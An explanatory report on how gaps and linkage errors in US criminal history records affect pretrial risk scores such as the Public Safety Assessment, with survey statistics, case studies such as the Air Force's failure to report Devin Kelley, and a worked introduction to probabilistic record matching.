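# Record linkage and data quality in criminal justice prediction: how a person's earlier contacts go unseen

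## How a criminal history is recorded and how risk scores use it

A criminal history is the list of a person's earlier dealings with police, prosecutors, courts and prisons. In the United States no single agency writes that list. Each agency records its own part of a case, mostly under its own numbers, and someone has to put the parts together later. According to *Disposition Reporting*, by Greenspan, Goggins and Perbix, officers consult the result at traffic stops, prosecutors when they weigh a case, and judges when they decide on bail or a sentence. In many places officials also use the list, with any gaps it has, to compute a risk score. The score is a number or category that estimates how likely a person is to be arrested again, miss court or otherwise return to the system.

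Rodolfa, Higuera Mendieta and colleagues, who built a prediction system with the Los Angeles City Attorney's Office, wrote in *Predictive Fairness to Reduce Misdemeanor Recidivism Through Social Service Interventions* (2020) that heavy caseloads and poor record linkage often keep a person's prior interactions from being considered when that person returns to the justice system. A prior interaction is any earlier recorded contact with that system, such as an arrest, booking, charge, conviction or missed court date. Record linkage means deciding which records, in one database or several, belong to the same person.

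### The path of a case

Dana Reyes, an invented example, is 24 and lives in Texas. An officer stops her outside a shop on suspicion of theft. If the officer lets her go with a warning, the police department may keep a note of it, but nothing enters her state criminal history. According to Greenspan and colleagues, the state offices that keep these histories add a record only when they can use a bodily characteristic, typically a fingerprint, to confirm whose it is.

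The officer arrests her instead. The police department opens a file under its own case number, and the county jail books her. The National Center for State Courts' *Disposition Reporting Information Exchange Package Definition* defines booking as creating the administrative record of an arrest, which usually involves photographing the person, noting a physical description, listing the charges and taking fingerprints. The jail also gives Reyes a booking number for this booking only, so she will get a different one if she returns next year.

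Her fingerprints and charges then go to the Texas Department of Public Safety, which runs the state's central repository of criminal history records. States have these repositories because local police generally have no arrangement for following what courts and agencies elsewhere do with a case, according to federal commentary in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. The arresting agency has seven days to report, according to the department's training guide, *Adult Arrest and Juvenile Referral Reporting*. The repository compares the new prints with those on file. Reyes has no earlier arrest, so it issues her an eight-digit state identification number, or SID, and her later arrests in Texas should all be linked to it. The repository also reports the arrest to the FBI, which assigns its own number, long known as the "FBI number". In *FBI Universal Control Numbers* (2015),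 the Law Enforcement Information Network told police agencies in Michigan that the FBI was replacing it with a Universal Control Number, or UCN.

The arrest also gets a number. In Texas, this is a ten-digit code called the TRN, with a four-character suffix for each offense (A001, A002 and so on).

Next the county prosecutor opens a case under another number and decides whether to file charges. The charges may change at this point, and again in a plea negotiation or at trial. Texas prosecutors must report their decision within 30 days. Neither prosecutors nor courts normally take fingerprints, so from here on the agencies identify Reyes by her name, her date of birth and whatever numbers the police passed along.

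In court she pleads guilty to a lesser charge. This is the disposition, the recorded outcome of an arrest or charge. Under the federal definition in the eCFR's *§ 20.3 Definitions*, dispositions also include a police decision not to refer a case to a prosecutor and a prosecutor's decision not to start proceedings. The court files the outcome under its own case number and reports it to the repository, ideally with the TRN and suffix so that the repository can attach it to the right arrest.

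The judge puts Reyes on probation for a year, and the probation office opens a supervision record. This record may be only loosely linked to the rest of the criminal history. In the Washington State Patrol's list of fields for such records, an agency must enter its own case number, the start and end dates, and the supervising officer's name and telephone number, but the date of arrest and the sentencing court are optional.

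| Step | Who writes the record | Number | What the number identifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest | Police department | Police case number | One incident |
| Booking | County jail | Booking number | One booking |
| Fingerprint check | State central repository | SID | A person, within the state |
| Fingerprint check | FBI | UCN (formerly FBI number) | A person, nationwide |
| Arrest report to the state | Arresting agency | Arrest tracking number (TRN in Texas) | One arrest |
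| Charge | Prosecutor | Prosecutor's case number | One case |
| Court outcome | Court | Court case number | One case |
| Supervision | Probation office | Agency case number | One period of supervision |

The repository's file records the whole case as one "cycle" with up to four segments: arrest, prosecution, disposition and supervision. Greenspan and colleagues treat an arrest with a matching disposition as the minimum for a complete record.

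Reyes's path is tidier than most. *Survey of State Criminal History Information Systems, 2022* (Goggins and DeBacco, 2024) lists Texas as one of only four states reporting that their statewide police agencies do not routinely release people on a citation without fingerprinting them.

### Tying the records to a person

Only two numbers in the table, the SID and the UCN, identify a person. The others identify events, and an event becomes part of Reyes's history only when someone links it to her. Linking it through fingerprints taken at arrest or booking produces a fingerprint-supported record. Without fingerprints, an agency has to compare names, birth dates and similar details, which Goggins and DeBacco call unreliable because different people can share them.

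Record linkage can make two kinds of error. A missed match occurs when the system treats two records of one person as belonging to different people. For example, if a clerk types "Reyez" and leaves out the SID, the linkage software may treat the court case as somebody else's, which makes Reyes's history too short. A false match occurs when the system combines records of two people into one person's history. If another Dana Reyes has the same birthday, the software may add her conviction to our Reyes's record, which makes that history too long.

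Fingerprints make both errors much less likely but do not eliminate them. Greenspan and colleagues say that false names and clerical mistakes often caused one person to have duplicate state records, but that such duplicates have become rare since booking stations began capturing prints electronically. Even so, the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *Records and Identification Bureau* is responsible for combining the records of people found to have more than one SID.

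Even when fingerprints support a criminal history file, a search for it may not use them. The Interstate Identification Index, the system through which states and the FBI exchange criminal histories, accepts inquiries by name and other identifiers. It uses the SID or UCN only after a hit, to fetch the records from each state that holds them. An inquiry under the wrong name can therefore miss a person's history even if good fingerprints support every entry.

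### What a risk score takes from the history

Suppose police arrest Reyes again two years later, this time in Dallas County. The county uses the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool that informs judges' decisions about releasing people before trial. Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah have adopted it statewide. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, the initiative that publishes the tool's documentation, lists many more counties and cities in *Implementing the PSA*.

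The philanthropy Arnold Ventures created the PSA in 2013. According to *Criminal Justice Data Used to Develop the Public Safety Assessment*, its researchers began with 960 possible risk factors and 1,515,051 cases from nine datasets, then narrowed the study to the 746,525 cases in which the defendant was released at some point before trial. They ended with nine factors, which Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* lists. The table below shows each factor with its points, taken from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), and marks the factors that depend on finding a past record. The three scores concern failure to appear in court, a new arrest, and a new arrest for a violent offense.

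| Factor | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest | Needs a past record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Age at current arrest | – | 2 if 22 or younger | – | No |
| 2. Current violent offense | – | – | 2, plus 1 if aged 20 or younger | No |
| 3. Pending charge at the time of the arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 | Yes |
| 4. Prior misdemeanor conviction | 1* | 1 | 1* | Yes |
| 5. Prior felony conviction | 1* | 1 | 1* | Yes |
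| 6. Prior violent conviction | – | 1, or 2 for three or more | 1, or 2 for three or more | Yes |
| 7. Prior failure to appear in the past two years | 2, or 4 for two or more | 1, or 2 for two or more | – | Yes |
| 8. Prior failure to appear older than two years | 1 | – | – | Yes |
| 9. Prior sentence to incarceration | – | 2 | – | Yes |

*One point in total for any prior conviction, whether misdemeanor or felony.

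Seven of the nine factors depend on a past record. They supply all 7 possible points for failure to appear, 11 of the 13 for a new arrest and 4 of the 7 for a new violent arrest. The totals for failure to appear and new arrest are each converted to a scale from 1 to 6, where 6 is the highest risk. The total for new violent arrest determines whether a "violence flag" is present.

The scales separate people by risk to some degree. *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) studied 10,872 felony cases in New Mexico. In the lowest risk category for failure to appear, 90% of defendants made their court dates, compared with 48.5% in the highest. The tool was less accurate at predicting violent arrests. The study started with 53,268 potential cases, but problems in the jails' booking and release records limited the main analysis to two of six judicial districts.

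To fill in the factors, an assessor searches local, state and national databases. Under Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022), the assessor may use only administrative data, and must ignore juvenile history and anything the person says in an interview. If the search misses one of Reyes's convictions, the assessor cannot count it even if she mentions it. The rules also settle most doubts in the defendant's favor. If the assessor cannot tell whether an out-of-state entry is a pending charge or a conviction, they do not count it, and if they cannot tell whether a conviction was for violence, they do not count it as violent. This seems fair, since the alternative is to hold something unproven against a person, but it means that a vague record can have the same effect as a missing one.

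The PSA is a fixed points table. The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand, but Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids hand scoring and requires software, to avoid human error. Software can add the points correctly and still produce a wrong score if the search for the person's records was bad.

For a machine-learned model, developers instead compute many quantities, called features, from the types and dates of past events, such as the number of bookings in the past year or the number of days since the last charge. A training procedure then uses old cases to set the weight of each feature. The Los Angeles model of Rodolfa and colleagues, for instance, used the number and type of earlier charges, earlier jail bookings, and the frequency and recency of past contacts. For misdemeanors, the PSA considers only whether a person has any conviction, so a second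 conviction for petty theft does not change the score. In a model built on counts and dates, both that second conviction and the month in which it happened can shift the prediction. Such a model uses more of the information in an accurate record, but more kinds of recording error can distort its predictions.

Either approach draws on several systems. *Potential Issues with Criminal Justice Data*, Baumgartner's notes from work on validating a risk assessment, lists pretrial, criminal history, arrest, jail and court data as possible sources. One jurisdiction may have several courts and jails that keep the same kind of data in different systems, and an agency that replaces its software may not transfer the full history.

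### Three ways in which history goes missing

Sometimes an event is missing because nobody recorded it in the file that the risk score uses, even if another file includes it. Under the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *Booking Numbers*, an adult gets no booking number if staff arrest them on a misdemeanor warrant, take them straight to court to post bail or pay a fine, and then release them. The court presumably has a record of the visit, but a model that counts jail bookings would miss the arrest. Likewise, a missed hearing does not count toward the PSA if the court does not respond with a warrant, summons or similar action.

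In other cases an agency recorded the event, but the record never reached the file that the assessor searches. The police may close a case without referring it to a prosecutor, and few states have a way to report this to the repository. Greenspan and colleagues write that many prosecutors also fail to report when they decline a case. Michigan's repository begins the histories it sends out with a warning that the response depends on what agencies have reported and that users should ask local agencies what other records they have.

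A record can also reach the repository but not be linked to the person. When a Texas court or prosecutor sends in a report that matches no arrest, the state's software moves it to a holding file and checks it against each new arrest. On February 28, 2023, the holding file contained 392,755 misdemeanor cases and 286,229 felony cases, according to the Texas Department of Public Safety. Some states show unmatched records next to a person's fingerprint-supported record, with a disclaimer, while others withhold them because no fingerprint confirms them.

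The line between missing and unlinked records is not perfectly sharp. If an officer gives someone a citation and takes no fingerprints, the repository gets no arrest record, and the court's later report may have no arrest record to attach to. The distinction still matters for remedies, because better matching software can recover a conviction filed under a misspelled name but cannot recover one that a clerk never sent.

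In all of these cases, the assessor's search finds nothing, which normally counts as having no history. The PSA's points table has no "unknown" option. In Utah Courts' *A Guide to Manually Calculating a Public Safety Assessment (PSA)* (2018), staff answer Yes or No to the conviction questions based on their searches. Utah's staff do not complete an assessment if the national database returns an unclear response, and the scoring manual forbids one while the state or national system is down. There is no comparable safeguard for a search that runs normally but misses something. If the search returns no past record at all, the person gets the lowest score for failure to appear and at most a 2 out of 6 for a new arrest. The violence flag also cannot appear, whatever the current charge, because it requires 4 points, and the current offense and the person's age can add up to only 3.

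## Where events drop out of the record before anyone searches it

The usual measure of how complete a state's criminal history file is the share of its arrests that have a final disposition. SEARCH, a consortium of state justice officials, has surveyed the administrators of the central repositories since 1989 for the Bureau of Justice Statistics (BJS), part of the US Department of Justice. The average was 69% in the 2020 survey, which the Office of Justice Programs published, and 73% in the 2022 survey, according to Goggins and DeBacco. More than a quarter of the arrests therefore still had no recorded outcome in 2022. BJS planned to publish the 2024 survey in July 2025, according to its planning document *Survey of State Criminal History Information Systems (SSCHIS)*. That survey does not seem to have come out by early December 2026, which leaves the 2022 figures as the latest.

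Some outcomes are missing because the case is still open, which is probably one reason why the average for arrests from the past five years is lower, at 65%. But open cases cannot explain the gaps in Mississippi, which has outcomes for 17% of all its arrests and 6% of its recent arrests. The table shows ten states from the 2022 survey.

| State | Arrests with a final disposition | Same, past five years only | Outcomes received that fit no arrest | Court outcomes waiting for entry |
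|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 98% | 85% | 2% | None |
| New Jersey | 91% | 96% | 4% | Some, number not given |
| Texas | 79% | 85% | 0% | None |
| Utah | 79% | 70% | 74% | 350,136 |
| Arizona | 73% | 37% | Not known | 6,234 |
| California | 63% | 53% | 26% | Some, number not given |
| Kentucky | 55% | 23% | 12% | None |
| Colorado | 28% | 50% | 51% | 522,114 |
| Massachusetts | 23% | 22% | 72% | None |
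| Mississippi | 17% | 6% | Not known | Some, number not given |

Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah all use the PSA statewide. Assessors in New Jersey and Kentucky apply the same points, although New Jersey's state file has outcomes for 96% of recent arrests and Kentucky's has them for 23%. Assessors also search local databases, which should close part of the gap.

The percentages are less reliable than they appear because states define a complete arrest differently. Kentucky and 29 other states count an arrest as complete once any outcome is recorded for it, while Texas and 18 others wait until every charge has an outcome. If police arrest someone on three charges and the court reports the outcome of only one, Kentucky would count the arrest as complete and Texas would not. The national average also gives Wyoming as much weight as California.

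Administrators report their own numbers, and some have had to correct them. Rhode Island's count of people on file fell from 308,000 to 132,000 between 2020 and 2022 because a vendor had miscounted. Over the same two years, California's share of arrests with a recorded outcome rose from 42% to 63%. The state has 12.2 million people on file and receives about a million arrest fingerprint records a year, so new arrests alone cannot explain the increase. Staff must have entered or matched many old outcomes, or changed how they count.

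Progress is hard to see over a longer period. In the Office of Justice Programs' *Survey of State Criminal History Information Systems, 1997*, 21 states and the District of Columbia had outcomes for at least 80% of their arrests from the previous five years. In 2022 only 15 states and the District did. Goggins and DeBacco advise caution with such comparisons, partly because many states now know more about their records than before, so some of the 1997 figures may have been too high.

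### Arrests without fingerprints

An officer who issues a citation typically writes down a name and a court date and lets the person go. Statewide police agencies in 45 states routinely issue citations without taking fingerprints. Two of those states limit the practice to minor violations, 27 extend it to misdemeanors, and 16 allow it for all offenses, including felonies.

If the officer had stopped Reyes in Utah, she might have left with a citation. The court would then file any conviction under her name and its own case number, and the repository would have no matching arrest record.

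According to the Office of Justice Programs, 30 states had a law or rule in 2020 requiring courts to order fingerprints from people who had not yet given them. But only 19 states had electronic fingerprint scanners in their courtrooms in 2022. They had 332 devices altogether, including 88 in Ohio, 42 in California and one in Iowa. Where a courtroom has no scanner, the person presumably has to go somewhere else to give prints, and may not go.

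How many arrests are missing from the record for this reason is unknown, because the survey counts the states that allow the practice, not the people whom police release. The share of arrests with a recorded outcome doesn't show the gap either, because it is calculated only from arrests in the file, which leaves out those without fingerprints. A state could cite half of its shoplifters without fingerprinting them and still report outcomes for 98% of the arrests in its file.

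The pandemic may have left similar gaps. Some agencies suspended fingerprinting for a time, so people arrested in 2020 without being fingerprinted could have those arrests missing from their histories. Repositories processed 10.5 million arrest fingerprint records in 2018 and 7.5 million in 2020, but part of that drop may reflect fewer arrests, and the totals do not separate the two causes.

### Outcomes that nobody sends

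When police do take prints, the repository has a record of the arrest, and the prosecutor's office or the court has to report the outcome. Mississippi's administrators told Goggins and DeBacco that this often fails there because of untrained court clerks, staff turnover, illegible handwriting, a court computer system with no link to the repository, and local updates that nobody forwards.

The outcomes of dropped cases are especially easy to lose. In 2022, 35 state repositories received final outcomes from local prosecutors and 14 did not. If a prosecutor in one of those 14 states declines to charge someone, no court case follows, so the arrest record may never show an outcome unless the police report it.

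Other outcomes arrive late. Sixteen states received final felony outcomes within a day, while Indiana took more than a year. Kansas took six months to a year to receive an outcome and another six months to a year to enter it, so a felony conviction there could take up to two years to appear in the state file. Someone who returns to court within that time may appear to have an open case and no conviction.

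In one thoroughly documented case, the US Air Force failed to report a conviction to the FBI. In November 2012, a general court-martial convicted Devin Kelley, an airman at Holloman Air Force Base in New Mexico, of assaulting his wife and stepson. The conviction should have prevented him from buying a gun from a licensed dealer, but the FBI had to know about it for a background check to block the sale. Kelley later passed the required checks and bought four guns from licensed dealers (BNN Bloomberg, 2018). On November 5, 2017, he opened fire at a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas, killing 26 people and wounding 22.

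Within hours of the Texas church shooting, officials discovered that the Air Force had never sent the FBI the shooter's fingerprints or the outcome of his trial (the "final disposition"). The Department of Defense's inspector general then interviewed 41 witnesses for the *Report of Investigation into the United States Air Force's Failure to Submit...* (2018). Policy had required the Air Force to send the fingerprints at several points, starting when investigators found probable cause. Axios' *Report shows Air Force failed to flag Texas church shooter to FBI six times* (2018) lists the missed occasions: June 2011 and February, June and November 2012 for the fingerprints, and November and December 2012 for the final disposition.

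The Air Force had six chances to report, but its investigators told the inspector general that they did not know they were supposed to send the prints, and the inspector general judged their training insufficient. Repeating a step adds little protection if the people responsible for it do not know about it. In earlier evaluations, the DoD Office of Inspector General had also found that the military services repeatedly failed to submit fingerprints and final dispositions.

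The gun dealer's background check ran normally and cleared the buyer because the FBI had no record of the buyer from the Air Force. Although a background check is not a risk score, an assessor's search can fail in the same way.

### Outcomes that fit no arrest

State repositories also receive court outcomes that they cannot link to a specific arrest. In 2022, these made up at least 10% of the outcomes received in 22 states, and at least 25% in 11 of those states. The highest shares were 96% in South Dakota, 78% in South Carolina and 74% in Utah.

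To attach an outcome to an arrest, the repository needs a detail that appears in both the court's report and the arrest record. The safest link is a number that the police or jail assign when they take fingerprints, like the TRN in Texas. Twenty-six states used such a number for court outcomes in 2020, according to the Office of Justice Programs. Thirty-six used the person's name, often with other details, but matching by name produces its own errors. A case that began with a citation may have no number to copy, and if a number was assigned at booking, a clerk may omit or mistype it.

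Utah reports outcomes for 79% of its arrests, even though it cannot match 74% of the outcomes it receives to arrests. Most of the unmatched outcomes may come from cases that began without fingerprints, which are not counted among the arrests used to calculate the 79%. This is a guess, and it would not explain a similar pattern in South Dakota, where statewide police do not routinely release people without fingerprinting them.

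States handle these unmatched outcomes differently, and many use more than one method. In 29 states, repository staff contact the court for more information. Twenty-three states put the outcome in a holding file for investigation, while 11 put it in a holding file and take no further action. Twenty-two states and the District of Columbia reject the report, so the outcome is recorded only at the court. Six states add the court's charges and outcome to the beginning or end of the person's history without linking them to an arrest, so an assessor can still see that there was a conviction.

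Texas reported that 0% of its outcomes fit no arrest, the figure shown in the table, yet two months later its holding file contained about 679,000 cases. The state received 914,300 outcomes in 2022, so a rounded 0% means fewer than about 4,600 unmatched outcomes that year. The holding file may have built up over many years, or Texas may not count a held case as unlinkable, since it checks the file daily against new arrests. Either way, a state can report almost no failures in a year and still have hundreds of thousands of court cases that no search of a person's history will show.

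Some outcomes have been received but not yet entered. The survey counts a court outcome as backlogged if staff have not entered it within 48 hours of receiving it. Twenty-seven states had a backlog at the end of 2022, totaling more than 4.2 million outcomes, down from over 7 million two years earlier. The true total is higher, because six of the 27 gave no number. Idaho alone had 1,156,777 outcomes waiting, for a file of 508,000 people. That is more than 19 times the number of outcomes it received in 2022.

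### How a blank outcome misleads

Suppose the outcome of Reyes's theft case never reaches the Texas repository. When police arrest her in Dallas County two years later, the assessor finds a theft arrest with no outcome recorded. The table shows how many points the theft arrest would add to her total on the PSA's new-arrest scale, depending on how the case ended and how the assessor interprets the missing outcome.

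| What really happened | Correct points | If the assessor ignores the old arrest | If the assessor treats it as a pending charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misdemeanor conviction | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Dismissal | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Case still open | 3 | 0 | 3 |

An assessor who ignores a blank case outcome may miss a conviction. Treating the case as pending can make a dismissed case look open, and a pending charge adds more to this risk score than any other factor. It can also overstate the risk of someone who was convicted, because a pending charge adds three points and a misdemeanor conviction adds only one. No single reading of the blank is right for pending cases, dismissals and convictions alike, so the assessor needs the actual outcome, usually from the court.

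Under the PSA's rules, assessors generally leave out what they cannot establish, so missing information should lower a score more often than raise it. Other users of the same records may interpret the gaps less favorably to the person. In 2020, according to the Office of Justice Programs, fingerprint checks for purposes such as jobs and licenses in 22 states returned arrests that were more than a year old and had no disposition. An employer who receives such a result may mistake a case that the prosecutor dropped years ago for an open one.

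A missing outcome lowers the score more when that outcome is serious. If Reyes had a felony conviction for a violent offense and a sentence to incarceration, that disposition would add one point for the felony, one for the violence and two for the sentence. Losing it would remove four of the 13 possible points from the new-arrest score, even though the arrest was on file with good fingerprints. A model that counts only arrests would be unaffected, but it would give a dismissed arrest the same weight as a conviction.

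### Juvenile records and paper files

Most repositories of adult criminal histories do not accept juvenile records, according to Goggins and DeBacco. These records often lack fingerprints, and state law usually makes them confidential. States do not have to send them to the FBI, and some are legally barred from doing so. The main exception is for minors tried as adults.

The omission makes no difference to the PSA, which ignores juvenile history. It would matter for a tool that uses a person's age at first arrest, because a 19-year-old with several juvenile arrests would appear to have had none. Devin Kelley's case shows how such a record can go unseen. Police in New Braunfels, Texas, arrested him for marijuana possession when he was 15. The juvenile probation office gave him six months of probation and later dismissed the matter. The DoD Office of Inspector General found that he answered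 on his enlistment form that he had never used marijuana or possessed any illegal drug.

Paper records are a shrinking problem, but a few states still have them. At the end of 2022, the criminal history files of about 4.6 million people, 4% of the national total, were not automated. Thirty states had no such files left, but they made up 28% of the total in Connecticut and West Virginia, and California had 963,500 of them. A computer search cannot read a paper file and can at best return a note that it exists.

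States have often digitized old paper records one person at a time. In 1997, 23 states with partly automated files converted a person's paper record when police arrested that person again. This saves a lot of data entry, since many people are never arrested again. But the old history becomes searchable only after the new arrest, and possibly after a judge has already decided on bail.

### Deletions, lawful and mistaken

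States also remove records on purpose. A sealed record still exists, but only certain officials or researchers can see it. Goggins and DeBacco define expungement as the destruction of all paper and electronic information about the arrest. In 2022, the states that track these numbers sealed nearly 1.2 million records and expunged more than 414,000. Pennsylvania and Georgia accounted for over four-fifths of the sealed records.

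The number of people whose records are erased can jump when a state automates the process. After years of delay, Connecticut finished erasing the records of about 170,000 eligible people in July 2026, according to *After delays, CT clears Clean Slate criminal erasure backlog* (Ingram, 2026).

Legislators decided that a lawfully erased event should no longer count, so a lower score after erasure is not an error in the way that a lost conviction is. Erasure can still cause problems if developers train a model on histories from before it and officials apply the model to histories from after, because the same list of prior interactions no longer means the same thing. Sealing may not affect a score at all. In Arizona, for example, courts, prosecutors and police can still see the full sealed record.

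In the United Kingdom, police records have been deleted by mistake. The country's police forces share the Police National Computer, which in 2021 was 47 years old and held data on about 13.2 million people, according to BBC News' *Deleted police records were on outdated 1970s IT system*. The policing minister told the House of Commons that police may not keep every record forever, so staff regularly weed the database (Malthouse, 2021, *2021 Statement on Data Loss at the Home Office*). The weeding exercise of January 9, 2021, was meant to delete records in cases that required no further action, according to UKAuthority's *Report calls for better management of Police National Computer*.

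The code for this exercise contained an error, which Thomas dates to the previous November in *The Home Office's deletion of important criminal records should not have happened*. When Thomas wrote, estimates of the loss still ran as high as 400,000 records. BBC News later reported a count of 209,550 offense records belonging to 112,697 people, along with 26,329 DNA records and 195 full fingerprint records.

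The government commissioned a review led by Lord Hogan-Howe, a former head of London's Metropolitan Police, and published its findings in the Home Office's *Independent Review Summary of Lessons Learned Report* (2021). The review pointed to failures in how the team was managed rather than blaming an individual engineer. Matthew Rycroft, the senior Home Office official, told a UK Parliament committee that the incident had also left in place some data that staff should have deleted. He said the Home Office had recovered all the deleted data and accepted all 21 recommendations.

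Ministers also told Parliament that the review confirmed a "minimal impact" on police investigations (Parallel Parliament, 2021). The Home Office was hardly neutral, but the claim is plausible because the problem came to light quickly. Malthouse was answering questions about it nine days after the deletion. The sudden loss of more than 200,000 records is hard to overlook, whereas a single conviction that a clerk forgets to report may go unnoticed for years, if anyone notices it at all.

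### Arrests in another state or country

An assessor who searches only one state's file misses every arrest made elsewhere. The Interstate Identification Index is meant to prevent this, but it covers less than the state files because it includes only felonies and certain misdemeanors, and only those submitted with fingerprints. At the end of 2022, Texas had 17.8 million people on file and 8.2 million records in the index, while New York had 8.2 million people on file and 4 million records in the index. The comparison is rough, because state files can include people who have died and the counting rules may differ. Even so, an assessor in Oklahoma can probably find far fewer Texas histories than an assessor in Dallas.

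The index also carries over any gaps from the state that holds the record. Twenty-six states have agreed to keep their own outcomes and supply them on request, so if an outcome is missing from the state file, no one who requests the record will see it. For other states, the FBI keeps copies, which Goggins and DeBacco note are not always as complete as the originals.

Federal arrests are a large part of what a single-state search leaves out. They account for 15.4 million of the 104.3 million records in the index, or about 15%. The index holds only 121,515 foreign records, so a person's arrests in other countries will rarely appear.

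These totals count records, and one person can have records in several places, so they do not give the share of people whose history a one-state search would cut short. Measuring that share requires following the same people across state lines, as BJS does in its multi-state studies of released prisoners. A search of only the releasing state's records would miss every new arrest for people rearrested only in other states, and would undercount new arrests for people rearrested both there and elsewhere. The share found among released prisoners would not apply directly to everyone police arrest, because people leaving prison tend to have longer histories than someone like Reyes.

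The multi-state studies also have gaps. In August 2026 the Bureau of Justice Statistics offered up to $1.75 million for help with the next ones, which will each use the histories of roughly 90,000 to 100,000 people. In its notice, *BJS FY 2026 Criminal History Record Assessment and Research Program (CHRARP)* (2026), the agency asks for recommendations on how to adjust the sampling weights for missing or partial criminal histories. The adjusted weights would let people with complete records stand in for similar people without them. This can improve an estimate for the whole group, but an assessor can't use it to correct one defendant's incomplete history.

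## How records are matched to a person

When no fingerprint or SID links two records, software has to compare their other details to determine whether they belong to the same person. *Record Linkage* (Assumpcao, 2024), a guide for courts, lists the details usually compared as names, addresses, birth dates, race and ethnicity, and external identification numbers such as a driver's license number.

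Matching records to a person normally takes six steps. The software cleans the fields, picks out the pairs of records worth comparing, compares each pair field by field, gives it a score, uses a threshold to decide which pairs to link, and groups the linked records by person.

### Cleaning and blocking

Cleaning puts the same information into the same form. The jail may have "Reyes, Dana M.", born "3/4/02", while the court has "DANA REYES", born "2002-03-04". A cleaning program splits each name into fields, removes punctuation and differences in capitalization, and writes every date the same way. It should also blank out placeholders, such as January 1, 1900 entered for an unknown birth date. Otherwise, everyone with that placeholder will seem to have the same birth date.

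Dasanaike (2026), in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, made one type of change at a time to North Carolina voter records and tried to link the altered records to the originals. Two widely used free programs, fastLink and Splink, handled light spelling errors well but failed when the first and last names were swapped, even though every letter was correct.

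Even a clean file has too many pairs of records to compare. Tahamont, Jelveh and colleagues (2023) drew the test data for *No ground truth?* from 1.3 million Oregon court cases, which form about 845 billion pairs. Blocking reduces the number of comparisons by comparing only records that share some feature, such as birth year. If the defendants' birth years were spread evenly over 50 years, blocking on birth year would leave about 17 billion pairs.

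The drawback of blocking is that two records in different blocks are never compared, however similar they are otherwise. Lauren, White and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic linkage with graphs*, illustrate this with the physicist Marie Curie, who was born Maria Salomea Skłodowska. If one record has "Salomea Skłodowska" and another "Marie Curie", blocking on first name or surname puts them in different blocks, and no later step can link them.

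The usual remedy is to block several times on different features and compare any pair of records that shares at least one block. For the North Carolina voters, Dasanaike used five blocking rules, including surname with first initial, and first name with surname initial. Together, these rules paired nearly every voter with the right record for comparison. A looser rule also helps. Name Match, another free tool, by default compares two records if their names are reasonably similar and their birth dates are within two character edits of each other. Swapping day and month, as in 04/03/2002 for 03/04/2002, changes two characters, so the dates are still close enough for the records to be compared.

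### Comparing two records

Deterministic linkage matches records by a fixed rule, the simplest being that chosen fields must agree exactly. It is easy to explain to a defendant or a judge, but it misses many true matches. Oregon's court files have a person number that shows which records belong to the same person. Among those records, Tahamont and colleagues found that 90.7% agreed exactly on birth date, 63.7% on name, and only 59.7% on both. Requiring both would therefore miss about two in five true matches.

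Most systems therefore also measure how close two values are. Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into the other. "Reyes" and "Reyez" are one edit apart.

Jaro-Winkler similarity runs from 0 to 1 and suits names, because it gives extra credit for a shared beginning. Let a and b be the lengths of the two names, c the number of letters they have in common at nearby positions, and t half the number of those letters that appear in a different order. The Jaro part is

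(c/a + c/b + (c − t)/c) / 3.

Winkler's adjustment adds 0.1 × p × (1 − Jaro) to the Jaro score, where p is the number of identical opening letters, up to four. "Reyes" and "Reyez" share four letters in the same order, so their Jaro score is (4/5 + 4/5 + 4/4)/3, or 0.87, and the adjustment raises it to 0.92. By default, fastLink treats scores of 0.94 or higher as full agreement and scores from 0.88 up to 0.94 as partial agreement, so this pair would count as partial agreement.

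Spelling is an imperfect guide to whether two records belong to the same person. "Robert" and "Roberta" are probably two people, but their names have a similarity score of 0.97, much higher than the 0.50 for "Robert" and "Bob", who may well be the same person.

Phonetic codes match names by sound rather than spelling. Soundex, the best known, keeps a name's first letter and turns the following consonants into digits, with similar sounds sharing a digit. "Reyes" and "Reyez" both become R200. "Ruiz" and "Ross" do too, so phonetic codes are often more useful for blocking than for deciding whether two records match.

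### Scoring: the Fellegi-Sunter model

Agreement on a birth date says far more than agreement on sex. The statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published the standard way of measuring this difference in 1969, and many matching programs still use it. Their approach is called probabilistic linkage, and it needs two numbers for each field:

- m is the chance that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person. It is below 1 because people move and change their names, and clerks make typing errors.
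- u is the chance that the field agrees when the records belong to two different people. It is above 0 because of coincidence.

A field's match weight, calculated from m and u, measures how strongly the field counts for or against a match. If the field agrees, the weight is log₂(m/u). If it disagrees, the weight is log₂((1 − m)/(1 − u)). Each positive point of weight doubles the odds that the two records belong to one person, and each negative point halves them.

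The numbers in this example are invented. The u for sex is 0.60 rather than 0.50 because most people in criminal files are men. If 72% are men, two people picked at random have the same sex about 60% of the time.

| Field | m | u | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 0.90 | 0.01 | +6.49 | −3.31 |
| First name | 0.92 | 0.02 | +5.52 | −3.61 |
| Birth date | 0.95 | 0.0001 | +13.21 | −4.32 |
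| Sex | 0.98 | 0.60 | +0.71 | −4.32 |

The model also requires the prior odds, which are the odds of a match before anyone looks at the fields. If one new arrest is compared with a file of a million people in which the person appears once, these odds are about one in a million.

If all four fields agree, the weights add up to 25.94. That corresponds to a factor of 2^25.94, or about 64 million. Multiplying this factor by the prior odds of one in a million gives odds of 64 to 1, which is a match probability of 64/65, or about 0.98.

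If Dana Reyes marries and takes her husband's surname before her next arrest, her first name, birth date and sex still agree, but the surname contributes −3.31 instead of +6.49. The total drops to 16.14, so the factor is about 72,000 and the odds are 0.072 to 1. The match probability is about 0.07, so a program that links only probable matches would leave her earlier theft out of her history.

| What the two records show (invented example) | Total weight | Match probability |
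|---|---|---|
| All four fields agree | 25.94 | 0.98 |
| Only the first name differs | 16.80 | 0.10 |
| Only the surname differs | 16.14 | 0.07 |
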